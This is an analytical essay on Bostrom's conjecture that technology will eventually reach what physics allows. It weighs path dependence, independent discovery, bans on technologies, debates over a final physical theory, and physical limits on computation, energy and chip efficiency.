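Even if discovery never ends, it might stop making people more capable. Most uses of a screwdriver add no new ability, since people could spear fish and prop doors open long before anyone made one. An endless supply of such uses would be like the new patterns in Bostrom's kaleidoscope.

Kauffman's biological examples are the best reply. Feathers first served as insulation or bristles, and their later use in flight gave animals an ability their ancestors lacked. The engine block is a weaker example, because a tractor with a stronger chassis would have pulled the same plough. New uses sometimes add capability, but Kauffman's argument does not guarantee that they always will. Economists' models of how ideas combine address how often new uses do so.

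Deutsch would reply that some inventions reach far beyond their original purpose. His favourite example is the modern computer, since one machine can run any program that fits in its memory. But universality can also set a limit. Once digits can write any whole number, nobody needs a more general way of writing them. If people learned to build anything that physics allows, given the instructions, Bostrom could say that they had gained the last basic capability and that all they had left to do was write instructions.

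Deutsch would answer that writing the instructions is the hard part, and that each new set is a real discovery. Bostrom counts a civilization as mature even if it lacks technologies it could easily develop, so the dispute depends on how hard the later discoveries are. A civilization could keep making easy discoveries forever and still be mature, but it will never be mature if important ones always take long and difficult work.

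## The view that technology will stop short of what physics allows

Deutsch and Kauffman doubt that there is a final state for technology to reach. Other people accept that physics sets a ceiling but expect humanity to stop below it. In one sense this is obviously true, because there are even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build, just as there are many possible proteins, in fact most of them, that the universe will never make. *Differential Technology Development* concedes this but calls the objection "uninteresting", because what matters is whether an advanced civilization could gain a significant capability if somebody wanted it.

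A more serious version of this view is that people will never develop some technologies that matter. An early lead for one technology might draw them away from a whole branch of others. They might also choose not to develop something, or run out of talent or money.

### Early leads and neglected branches

Economists call a process path dependent when early accidents strongly affect where it ends up. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy borrows a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould expected a radically different result. Clancy asks whether a rerun of human history would produce railroads, computers and the internet.

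He first argues that it might not. Inventors largely work by combining things, the number of combinations is enormous, and people explore them haphazardly. A few of the options they find get an early lead, often by luck. That lead then grows, because the first technology in a market tends to get the investment, set the standard and shape the regulations that later ones must meet.

But a huge space of possible technologies matters little if the useful part is small. Clancy adds that people can probably discover the same laws of nature by many routes, and that inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution cannot. He concludes that path dependence is strong but limited. Governments can do a lot to change the timing, order and details of inventions, but the major kinds of technology will probably be invented eventually. This is close to Bostrom's view.

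Wars that cut scientists off from each other offer a rough substitute for rerunning history. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Judging by the titles of their papers, the topics studied by scientists on the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. The difference then stopped growing but did not fully disappear.

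The Cold War lasted longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When the Soviet Union opened up, he found that scientists there had done a lot of work on such problems.

These cases show that a large part of the world's scientists can overlook an idea for decades, but not that humanity as a whole would, since somebody did find the Soviet results. They do raise a worry about the future, because if all scientists belong to one community and follow the same fashions, there is no separate group to find what they miss.

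### Inventors who had the same idea

The main evidence against strong path dependence is that inventors working separately have repeatedly arrived at the same inventions. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes them as noting that at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railroad, and asking whether railroads and electric motors did not make the electric railroad inevitable. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 examples in 1961. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), he also noticed that people had been independently discovering multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century.

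Clancy objects that such lists show only that this can happen. Measuring how often it happens requires counting all ideas, including those that only one person had. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein models in a shared database, and for 2.9% of proteins more than one team had independently done the work. Only about 0.02% of American patent applications led to a formal dispute over who invented first.

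Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long the world would wait for an idea if its discoverer dropped it. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54–67%. This is a strong objection to the claim that inventions arrive on schedule.

Bostrom sets no deadline, and over long periods the same figures support his conjecture. If the chance of finding the idea is 2% a year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after a thousand years is about one in 600 million. At 0.1% a year, that chance is about 37% after a thousand years and about one in 22,000 after ten thousand.

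This arithmetic assumes that the yearly chance of discovery stays constant, and Clancy warns that it might not. It could rise as people fill in the knowledge around the idea, or fall as they move on to other things. If it started at 2% and fell by a hundredth of its value each year, there would be about a 13% chance that nobody would ever find the idea. Some ideas could therefore stay undiscovered forever, but only if interest in a subject fades faster than better tools make its ideas easier to find.

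Clancy also thinks that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important, and uncommon for the rest. This supports Bostrom's conjecture, which covers only important capabilities, though less so where nobody can see an idea's importance beforehand.

### Refusing to build things

People have often tried to stop a technology. *Differential Technology Development* collects many of these attempts, including some that failed. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but failed because code crosses borders too easily. The scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos without state oversight.

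Restraint has worked better with some weapons. Governments agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them on a battlefield, and interest in them appears to be low. The treaty against biological weapons lacks an enforcement system like the one for chemical weapons, but a strong taboo seems to have limited the spread of biological weapons so far. The risk may be growing, however. Governments have mostly renounced the weapons and not the underlying biology, because doctors need much of it.

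Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can make the technology cheaply in small places that are hard to monitor. None of the bans in the collection was completely effective.

People who think humanity can choose not to develop a technology often cite human cloning. Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that in 1998, soon after researchers in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep, Richard Seed announced that cloning people was inevitable and that if he didn't do it, someone else would. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. But hardly anyone wanted human cloning, so the fact that most countries banned it is weak evidence that they could stop a technology many people badly wanted. Humanity may also be close to having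 the capability and choosing not to use it, which Bostrom's conjecture allows.

Weather warfare is a similar case. American forces tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, credit a 1976 treaty with curtailing further research. The technique was limited and unreliable, so it is hard to tell how much effect the treaty had.

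All these successes are at most a few decades old, so we can't infer from them whether a renunciation would hold everywhere for tens of thousands of years, as Bostrom requires.

### Is the course of technology already fixed?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further than Bostrom. They claim that people will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not keep from the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

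Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. They also point to isolated societies. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, currency, a concept of zero and a tax bureaucracy.

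Regulation has held back nuclear power in the United States, but they point out that coal and gas are decent substitutes. A better test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to prevent it. They say cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and only one generation has passed.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago answers with inventions that people missed, ignored or lost. The Maya built paved causeways, one of them over sixty miles long, but put no carts on them, so bad roads seem a poor explanation for why Mesoamericans used wheels only on toys. Greek craftsmen made a geared machine for astronomical calculations in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

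These examples seriously weaken the claim about order but do little to weaken the completion conjecture, because people did eventually get carts, calculating machines and durable concrete. Drago expects this reply and calls it unfalsifiable, which is fair, since the conjecture sets no dates.

He also thinks that Barnett and colleagues fall back on a weaker claim when challenged. They begin by saying that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and end by saying that nobody can prevent technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. If nobody develops some technology, they can always say that its advantage was too small. His example of people steering technology is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels.

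Drago adds that Mechanize recruits for its cause, which people who believed that cause was inevitable would not need to do. This objection is weaker, because one can consistently think that something is bound to happen and want it to happen sooner.

Jan Kulveit's objection, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, bears more on the distant future. Humanity is not very good at acting together now, but that could change, and a civilization that could make collective decisions and carry them out could choose which of the possible technologies to develop. Past failures to enforce bans are poor evidence about such a civilization.

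Cremer and Kemp accuse existential risk studies of determinism and cite Bostrom's conjecture as an example. They argue that the field's leading texts often treat dangerous technologies as the natural product of a nearly autonomous process, and so neglect the political and economic forces that produce them. Scholars who think this way tend to dismiss bans and recommend developing the safer technologies first. Like Nielsen, Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be safer. They also doubt that adjusting the speed of many linked fields is easier than banning one.

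The charge is only partly fair to the conjecture itself. Bostrom does not specify the order of inventions or how people will use their capabilities, and his claim applies only if research continues. *Differential Technology Development* is also pessimistic about bans without assuming that technology has a will of its own. It argues that many people can develop things separately, and that any large group contains some who will do what the others have renounced. The charge is more convincing against writers who infer from the conjecture that bans are pointless.

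### When minds or budgets run out

People might also keep trying and fail. In *The End of Science* (1996), Horgan argued that scientists had already made the greatest discoveries, such as evolution and quantum mechanics, and that nothing comparable would follow. Researchers would fill in details or turn to speculation that nobody could test. But he meant pure science and expected applied science to continue for a long time, so he could be right without technology stalling soon.

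The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some features of reality may be beyond the capacity of human brains, much as quantum theory is beyond a monkey. Deutsch rejects comparisons like this one. Rees allows that machines or our remote descendants might understand what we cannot, so the limit he describes applies only to our species.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued on economic grounds in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of total effort, because each advance needs more powerful instruments than the last. If, for example, each further step of the same size required total effort to grow tenfold, a field that had worked for ten years on a constant budget would need another 90 years for its next step and another 900 for the one after.

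Under Rescher's rule, progress stops only if resources are finite, since a logarithm grows without limit. A civilization that could eventually do a trillion times as much research as it has done so far would get twelve more steps. The rule does not determine whether those steps would reach the ceiling or fall far short of it.

Artificial intelligence might remove the limit set by human minds. A machine could have far more memory than a brain, and engineers could run many copies of it at once. AI would also make research budgets go further by making researchers cheaper, but an accelerator would still need steel and electricity. If AI cut the cost of all research a millionfold, the rule in the example, that each step costs ten times as much as the last, would allow six more steps. Machines might do better by choosing experiments more cleverly, so that the cost rises less than tenfold per step.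 How much AI would help depends on how much of the cost of research is thinking and how much is apparatus.

### Which of these would refute the conjecture?

Many examples of missing technology concern particular devices, while Bostrom's conjecture is about abilities, such as running factories on mechanical power. Cremer and Kemp note that early industrialists adopted coal-fired steam engines when water mills were still more reliable and efficient, because they could put the engines in cities full of people desperate for work. Factories would still have had mechanical power if the industrialists had kept using water mills.

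An ability needs only one successful route, but it may stay out of reach if every route requires a step that fails. When one technology has such a bottleneck, another may provide the same ability without it. Gwern's *Technology Forecasting* gives the example of improving human genomes by selecting embryos over many generations in a laboratory. This method requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, and probably has only one workable procedure. Researchers could instead synthesize a whole genome, for which there are several competing methods.

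Path dependence therefore undermines the conjecture only if people permanently neglect every route to an important ability, but the evidence of neglect covers only decades or centuries. A ban would likewise undermine the conjecture only if the ban closed every route while other research continued.

A single limit on minds or budgets, by contrast, could block many routes at once. An important ability might be physically possible but too hard for any mind that people could build to discover, or it might cost more to discover than they could ever spend. Bostrom admits that this is one of two ways his conjecture could be false.

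## Would a final theory of physics put a cap on technology?

Bostrom's ceiling on technology depends on the laws of physics, which physicists have not finished discovering. Many hope to find a final theory, a single set of basic laws from which all the others follow. If they found one, they would know what is physically possible, but engineers could still have technologies left to develop. Engineers might also run out of important inventions before physicists find a final theory.

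### Why Weinberg expected a final theory

The physicist Steven Weinberg made the best-known case for a final theory in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992). Scientists explain one law by a deeper one, as when they explain the rules of chemistry by the laws that govern electrons. Weinberg pictured each explanation as an arrow and argued that the arrows converge when traced backwards. *Back to the Future* (Dugger, 1993), a review of the book, quotes him comparing them to meridians that meet at the North Pole. Some theories have already merged. James Clerk Maxwell combined the separate theories of electricity, magnetism and light in the nineteenth century, and Weinberg shared a Nobel Prize for uniting electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay.

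This argument rests on a few centuries of history, and the convergence could stop. The philosopher Karl Popper suggested that physicists might instead find an endless chain of deeper and deeper principles. Weinberg thought it more likely, and more disturbing, that a final theory exists but people will never learn it, perhaps because they are not intelligent enough.

The New York Review of Books (1993) credited Steven Weinberg with an unqualified "yes" on whether a final theory exists, but in a newspaper article that year he admitted that nobody can be sure. When Glausiusz asked him in *Physicist Steven Weinberg* how close physicists were to finding one, he answered, "Damned if I know." In a later interview, Scientific American's *Nobel Laureate Steven Weinberg Still Dreams of Final Theory*, he still expected a final theory but was less confident that people would find it this century. The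 Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, does not explain why particles have the masses they do, and it leaves out gravity, dark matter and dark energy.

A final theory, by Weinberg's definition, would end only the search for principles that have no deeper explanation (quoted in Kiefer 2023, *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*). Weinberg (1998) compared particle physicists to Christians and Jews, who expect history to reach a climax, and other scientists to believers in endless reincarnation. He thought the other scientists would always have interesting problems, such as turbulence and high-temperature superconductivity. So even the leading advocate of a final theory did not expect it to finish science, let alone engineering.

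### Does Gödel's theorem rule one out?

In 1979 Stephen Hawking suggested that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century. He had changed his mind by his 2002 lecture, *Godel and the End of Physics*. One reason was that M-theory, which grew out of string theory, is a family of theories that each work only in certain conditions, and nobody had found a single version that worked in all of them.

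His other reason was an analogy with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths about whole numbers unprovable. Gödel's proof uses a statement that refers to itself, and Hawking argued that physical theories refer to themselves too, because physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe. Storing a model also takes energy, and too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. This limits how much information a region can hold, so no model could describe the world at every point, as exact prediction would require.

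Hawking presented this as a suggestion, and it applies to a more ambitious kind of theory than Weinberg's. Hawking wanted rules that would, in principle, let people predict the future as accurately as they liked. Weinberg was looking for principles that can't be explained by deeper ones, and physicists might find those even if nobody could store enough information to predict everything.

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that Gödel's theorem makes physics inexhaustible. He partly hoped this was so, and Stöltzner quotes him as saying that he would be disappointed if a finite set of equations described all of physical reality. Replying to Dyson in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2006), the logician Solomon Feferman objects to the analogy between mathematics and physics. He grants that if physicists wrote their laws as a formal system that included arithmetic,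 some statements about numbers would remain undecidable, but the physical laws in the system might still be complete. He adds that physicists rarely need the higher arithmetic in which such statements arise.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make the stronger claim that no purely algorithmic theory of everything is possible. They treat a theory of quantum gravity, which they expect to explain how space and time arise, as a finite list of axioms with rules for calculating from them. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements cannot be derived this way. They take these to include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They propose adding a "truth predicate", a non-computable rule that certifies the truths the axioms miss, and infer that no computer could simulate the universe.

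In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as a personal project, Redden (2025) replies that they confuse what people can prove about a system with what the system can do. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. No general procedure can decide whether any starting pattern will ever settle down, yet a computer can run every pattern one step at a time. The universe would be impossible to simulate only if its next step depended on the answer to an undecidable question, and nobody has evidence that it does.

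Redden's reply seems right, and Feferman's objection applies as well. Faizal and colleagues assert that the unprovable statements include facts about black holes, but Gödel's theorem guarantees only that some statements about numbers are unprovable. Their truth predicate also gives physicists no way to find out which statements it applies to.

A better example is a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every material that quantum theory can describe, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But as Kiefer notes, the proof depends on an infinite number of particles. Engineers work with finite samples, which they can measure, so the lack of a universal method of prediction does not put any particular material out of their reach.

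If Faizal and colleagues were right, the cap on technology might be higher than people think. Someone might be able to use the processes that settle undecidable questions to build a machine that could solve problems no ordinary computer can.

Kiefer argues that physicists could never decide whether a theory was final unless space and time come in discrete units and the world is finite. Otherwise, he thinks, they run into a question about the size of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle. This argument is weak, because no prediction that physicists test seems to depend on the answer. A simpler reason to accept his conclusion is that no experiment can exclude deeper laws whose effects appear only at energies nobody has reached, so physicists might have the final theory without knowing it.

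### From laws to inventions

Even if physicists found a final theory and knew that they had, they would still have a great deal to discover. The physicist Philip Anderson explained why in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that people who know those laws can use them to work out everything that happens. Large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody would guess from studying a few.

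Anderson's best example is superconductivity, in which a material carries electric current without resistance. Physicists had all the basic laws they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone succeeded. He also imagines an intelligent being made of gas, perhaps on Jupiter, who might find an ordinary crystal more baffling than superfluid helium, a liquid that flows without friction. This being could know all our equations yet never think of making a solid tool.

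But engineers do not always have to wait for an explanation. Experimenters found superconductivity in 1911, long before anyone understood it. Time's *Will We Have A Final Theory Of Everything?*, looking back on the twentieth century, listed protein folding among the things that people could not understand without radically better methods of calculation. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of a great many proteins without solving the underlying equations of physics, mostly by learning from shapes that biologists had already measured.

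Anderson's argument is therefore good evidence that invention would continue long after the last basic law is discovered, but not that it would continue forever.

### Would new laws matter to engineers?

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that people already know the laws that govern the particles and forces making up everyday objects, though he does not claim that anyone understands all the ways those objects behave. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), which criticizes his conclusions about souls, quotes him calling the Dirac equation "the *correct* description of how electrons behave at everyday energies".

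Carroll argues that quantum field theory links how a particle affects ordinary matter to how easily physicists can produce it. If an unknown particle interacted strongly enough with atoms to affect a bridge or a brain, physicists should have made it by colliding ordinary particles, but they have searched and not found one. Any undiscovered particles must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to make a difference in daily life. Physicists have also searched for new forces, and any that remain must be extremely weak or act only over tiny distances.

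Hawking agreed, at least for a while, saying that the Standard Model seemed adequate for all practical purposes for the next hundred years. He also joked that Dirac would have made a fortune from royalties on every television and computer if he had patented his equation. So new basic laws mattered a lot to engineers in Dirac's time.

Physicists have wrongly claimed before that their field was nearly complete. *A few excerpts from Dreams of a Final Theory by Steven Weinberg* (2025) reproduces Albert Michelson's 1894 remark that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles. It also describes how a professor in Munich advised the young Max Planck against studying science because there was nothing left to discover. Planck later started the quantum revolution, without which engineers could not have designed transistors.

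Carroll has a better case than Michelson had. Physicists in 1894 could not explain why atoms give off particular colours of light or what keeps the Sun shining, so they had plenty of evidence that their laws were missing something about ordinary matter. The gaps in today's physics mostly concern conditions far from ordinary life, such as the early universe and the insides of black holes. A deeper theory is therefore unlikely to transform medicine or construction.

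Knowing the laws of physics at everyday energies may not be enough to determine the limits of technology, because a civilization near those limits could work at much higher energies. It might build enormous accelerators or use black holes as power stations, where unknown laws could matter.

### Limits that rest on unfinished physics

Any limit on technology is only as certain as the physical law it follows from, and new laws can tighten or loosen such limits. Newton's physics set no maximum speed, but Einstein's theory of relativity did. Relativity also implied that matter contains vast amounts of energy, which nobody knew in 1894. Hawking's work with Jacob Bekenstein on black holes later revealed a limit on how much information a region can store.

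Future physics might also raise the limits on technology. In 1931 Dirac proposed magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole, but nobody has found one. Some theories that unify the forces predict that heavy monopoles would make protons decay on contact. If they exist and engineers could collect them, a power station could turn most of the mass of ordinary matter into energy, whereas fusing hydrogen into helium converts less than 1% of the hydrogen's mass.

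Dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, also affects the ceiling, because it determines how much matter a civilization could ever collect. Let *a*(*t*) be the size of the universe at time *t* relative to its size now. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light *c* can eventually reach a galaxy whose present distance is less than

*D* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*),

where the integral runs from now to the end of time. If the universe grows exponentially at a rate *H*, so that *a* = e^(*Ht*), then *D* is *c*/*H*, which is finite, and the galaxies beyond it are lost forever. If the expansion eventually slows for good without reversing, the integral grows without limit and a patient enough traveller could reach any galaxy.

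Most cosmologists have assumed that dark energy has a constant density, in which case the expansion becomes close to exponential and the limit is roughly 16 billion light years. In March 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. They combined DESI's map of over 14 million galaxies and quasars with data on supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang. The result differed from a constant density by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernovae they used, which is short of the five that physicists usually require to claim a discovery.

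Even if the signal is real, it does not show that every galaxy is within reach. That would require dark energy to weaken enough to end the acceleration permanently, and DESI can observe only the past. If the density of dark energy eventually became negative, the universe could collapse, leaving a civilization limited time to act. Physicists cannot say which will happen until they know what dark energy is.

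More matter might also add little capability. In the example based on Rescher's rule, a thousand times as much matter yields only three more steps. Researchers billions of light years apart would also have to wait billions of years for each other's results.

### What each outcome would mean for the conjecture

If physicists found a final theory and had good reason to trust it, "possible technology" would have a fixed meaning, and engineers could permanently rule out anything the theory forbids. This would help Bostrom's case but would not prove his conjecture, because the permitted capabilities might still be endless, or some might be too difficult for anyone to develop.

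Deutsch expects an endless series of theories, which would be a serious problem for Bostrom only if new laws kept providing important new abilities. In that case, technological maturity might be impossible. But Carroll's argument suggests they might not, since each deeper theory could concern conditions further removed from anything people want to do. Technology could then level off while physicists kept finding new laws.

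A final theory might also exist but be impossible to test. Horgan wrote in *The End of Science* that probing the scale of string theory directly would take an accelerator 1,000 light years around. This would usually matter little to engineers, because nobody can build a machine that uses a law without being able to create the conditions in which that law matters. Such a machine would not count as a possible technology in Bostrom's sense.

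The exception would be an effect that is easy to produce once people know how but almost impossible to find by accident. The nuclear reactor is a partial example. Engineers built the first one in 1942 by stacking uranium and very pure graphite, but they would hardly have thought of it without knowing that neutrons split uranium atoms, which physicists had learned from simple experiments. If an equally useful arrangement depended on a law that nobody could test, people might have the materials for it and never put them together, and the conjecture would be false.

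## Physical limits on computation, energy and engineering

Physicists don't yet know all the laws of nature, but the laws they trust already limit how fast or efficient many machines could ever be. Some limits are absolute and apply to anything made of matter and energy. Engineering limits are much lower, because engineers have to use materials that hold together. Local limits apply to what people can do in one place, such as the surface of the Earth, without making it unlivable. People often quote an absolute limit as though engineers might get close to it, or a local limit as though it applied to a civilization that could go elsewhere.

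### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must spend to erase a bit, a single 0 or 1. His fellow physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why there is a minimum. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, the information about the old value has to go somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules. This raises the entropy of the surroundings (roughly, their disorder) by at least *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Adding that much entropy at a temperature *T* takes heat of at least

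*E* = *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit (the Landauer limit) is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that limit, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, could erase more than 10²⁰ bits.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, because anyone who knows the output knows the input. AND does lose information, since three different pairs of inputs give the output 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any calculation using only operations that it could undo, so the limit does not apply to all computation.

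Running computers cold saves energy only where the surroundings are cold too. According to the formula, a bit erased at 3 kelvin would give off a hundredth of the heat of one erased at 300 kelvin. But on Earth a refrigerator would have to pump that heat into surroundings at 300 kelvin, and even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work for each joule it moves. The total energy is the same as for erasing the bit at room temperature.

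### What one kilogram could compute

Energy also limits a computer's speed. To perform an operation, a computer has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Quantum theory describes a state as a combination of energy levels, each of which oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The new state is fully distinguishable when these oscillations cancel out. *Spacetime foam* (2008) reproduces Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's proof, which uses the inequality cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*) to show that this takes at least *h*/(4*E*), where *E* is the computer's average energy above its lowest level and *h* is Planck's constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 4*E*/*h* operations a second.

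Lloyd applied this to a laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its total energy, by *E* = *mc*², is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors would not raise this limit, because each would have less energy and run more slowly. The laptop could not quite reach this rate, because thermal noise would give its state a trace of every state available to it, and *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that such a system never attains the limit.

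Bekenstein's limit on the information a region can store is also a limit on a computer's memory. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, gives it as a ratio between energy, size and entropy, and it implies that a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

2π*ER* / (*ħc* ln 2) bits,

where *ħ* is *h*/2π and *c* is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole holds as much as the bound allows. A litre of any mass could therefore hold at most about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, and reaching that number would mean squeezing seven times the mass of the Earth into it.

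Lloyd's laptop would fall well short of Bekenstein's bound. If its whole mass turned into light that filled its one-litre volume, the light would have a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin and could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. No known box could contain it. Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee that anyone will ever attain these limits, however ingenious computer designers become.

### What stable matter allows

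Today's computers are much slower than Lloyd's because almost all of their energy is in the mass of their atoms, where it does no computing, and because they use many electrons to store each bit. Engineers can reduce the number of electrons per bit, and experimenters have already built tiny quantum computers that store a bit on a single particle and flip it as fast as the energy they apply permits.

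The first is much harder to avoid, since a computer that used the energy in its own mass would explode. Chemical bonds hold ordinary matter together, and the bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If every atom in a kilogram of carbon used that much energy, the limit of 4*E*/*h* would be about 2 × 10⁴¹ operations a second, roughly three billion times below Lloyd's figure. Even this is too high for a working machine, because one that used as much energy in every atom as its bonds contain would soon fall apart.

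Chemical bonds limit other machines too. In a thin spinning hoop, the tension in the material is its density multiplied by the square of its speed, so the hoop breaks at a speed of

*v* = √(strength / density).

A spinning hoop of strong steel bursts when its rim reaches about 500 metres per second. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is the strongest material anyone has measured, and a perfect hoop of it would burst at about 7.6 kilometres per second. Engineers can therefore improve on steel flywheels by only a factor of about 15 in speed, or a little over 200 in energy stored per kilogram. They cannot make bonds much stronger, because quantum mechanics and the charge of the electron fix how strongly atoms bind to each other.

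Power stations have even less room for improvement. Carnot's limit says that a heat engine can turn at most 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*h and *T*c are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold sides. With steam at 600°C and surroundings at 27°C, the limit is 66%. A hotter engine could do better, but no known solid survives much above 4,000°C, so anything hotter would have to be kept away from the engine's walls. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites estimates that at least half the energy people use becomes waste heat during conversion. Perfect conversion would less than triple the useful work people get from each unit of fuel, unless the wasted share is two-thirds or more.

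The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a large machine can communicate. A chip that runs at three billion cycles a second cannot get an answer within one cycle from anything more than five centimetres away. Extra processors may sit idle on problems whose steps must be done in order.

### How far could chips improve?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, includes a calculation about arithmetic operations per joule.

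Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and rounding the result to 8 bits turns 16 bits into 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to cover intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is about 3 million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, more than the roughly 10¹³ operations per joule that chips performed in early 2025.

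The starting figure seems roughly right. Nvidia's best chips of that time performed about 10¹⁶ operations a second on about a kilowatt, which is 10¹³ per joule, but only with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its next chip, Rubin, would reach 5 × 10¹⁶ of these operations a second. If it draws about two kilowatts, as trade reports suggest, that is 2.5 × 10¹³ per joule. A 4-bit operation needs to erase only about half as many bits, so the ceiling doubles as well, and the gap is 6.4 orders of magnitude. Chips usually fall short of these peak figures in practice, which makes the gap a little larger.

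The assumption of 10 erasures is much more doubtful. An ordinary circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers by forming 64 partial products and adding them, and it erases nearly all the intermediate results. If it erases 200 bits, it would have to undo most of its steps to get down to 10, which is already a kind of reversible computing.

Heat also causes errors. If a barrier of energy *E* keeps a bit in place, the chance that heat flips it is about e^(−*E*/*kT*). At Landauer's minimum this chance is one half, so the bit would be random. With a barrier of 40*kT*, a chip that switched 10¹⁸ bits a second would make about four errors a second, which it could correct. But a chip that dissipates the barrier energy at each switch uses nearly 60 times Landauer's minimum.

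| Assumption about the chip | Room for improvement over 10¹³ operations per joule |
|---|---|
| 10 erasures per operation, at Landauer's limit | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
| 200 erasures per operation, at Landauer's limit | 5.2 |
| 200 erasures per operation, at 40*kT* each | 3.4 |
| Present chip technology (Epoch AI's estimate, which Forethought cites) | 2.3 |

The two middle rows use illustrative numbers, but they show why conventional chips would probably stop improving well before they had gained 6.5 orders of magnitude. The engineering limit could be a thousand times lower than the limit given by Landauer's formula.

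Reversible computing would allow more operations per joule. In Bennett's scheme, a computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the whole calculation backwards until its memory is blank again. This takes more memory and at least twice as many steps, and the computer still uses energy to erase errors and old answers. It also has to run slowly to save energy, because the heat lost in each step usually falls in proportion to the speed. A chip running at a tenth of the speed would lose a tenth of the energy per step, but it would take ten such chips to do the same work in the same time. Operations per joule would then have no fixed maximum, and the limit would depend on how much hardware people were willing to build.

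### Waste heat on one planet

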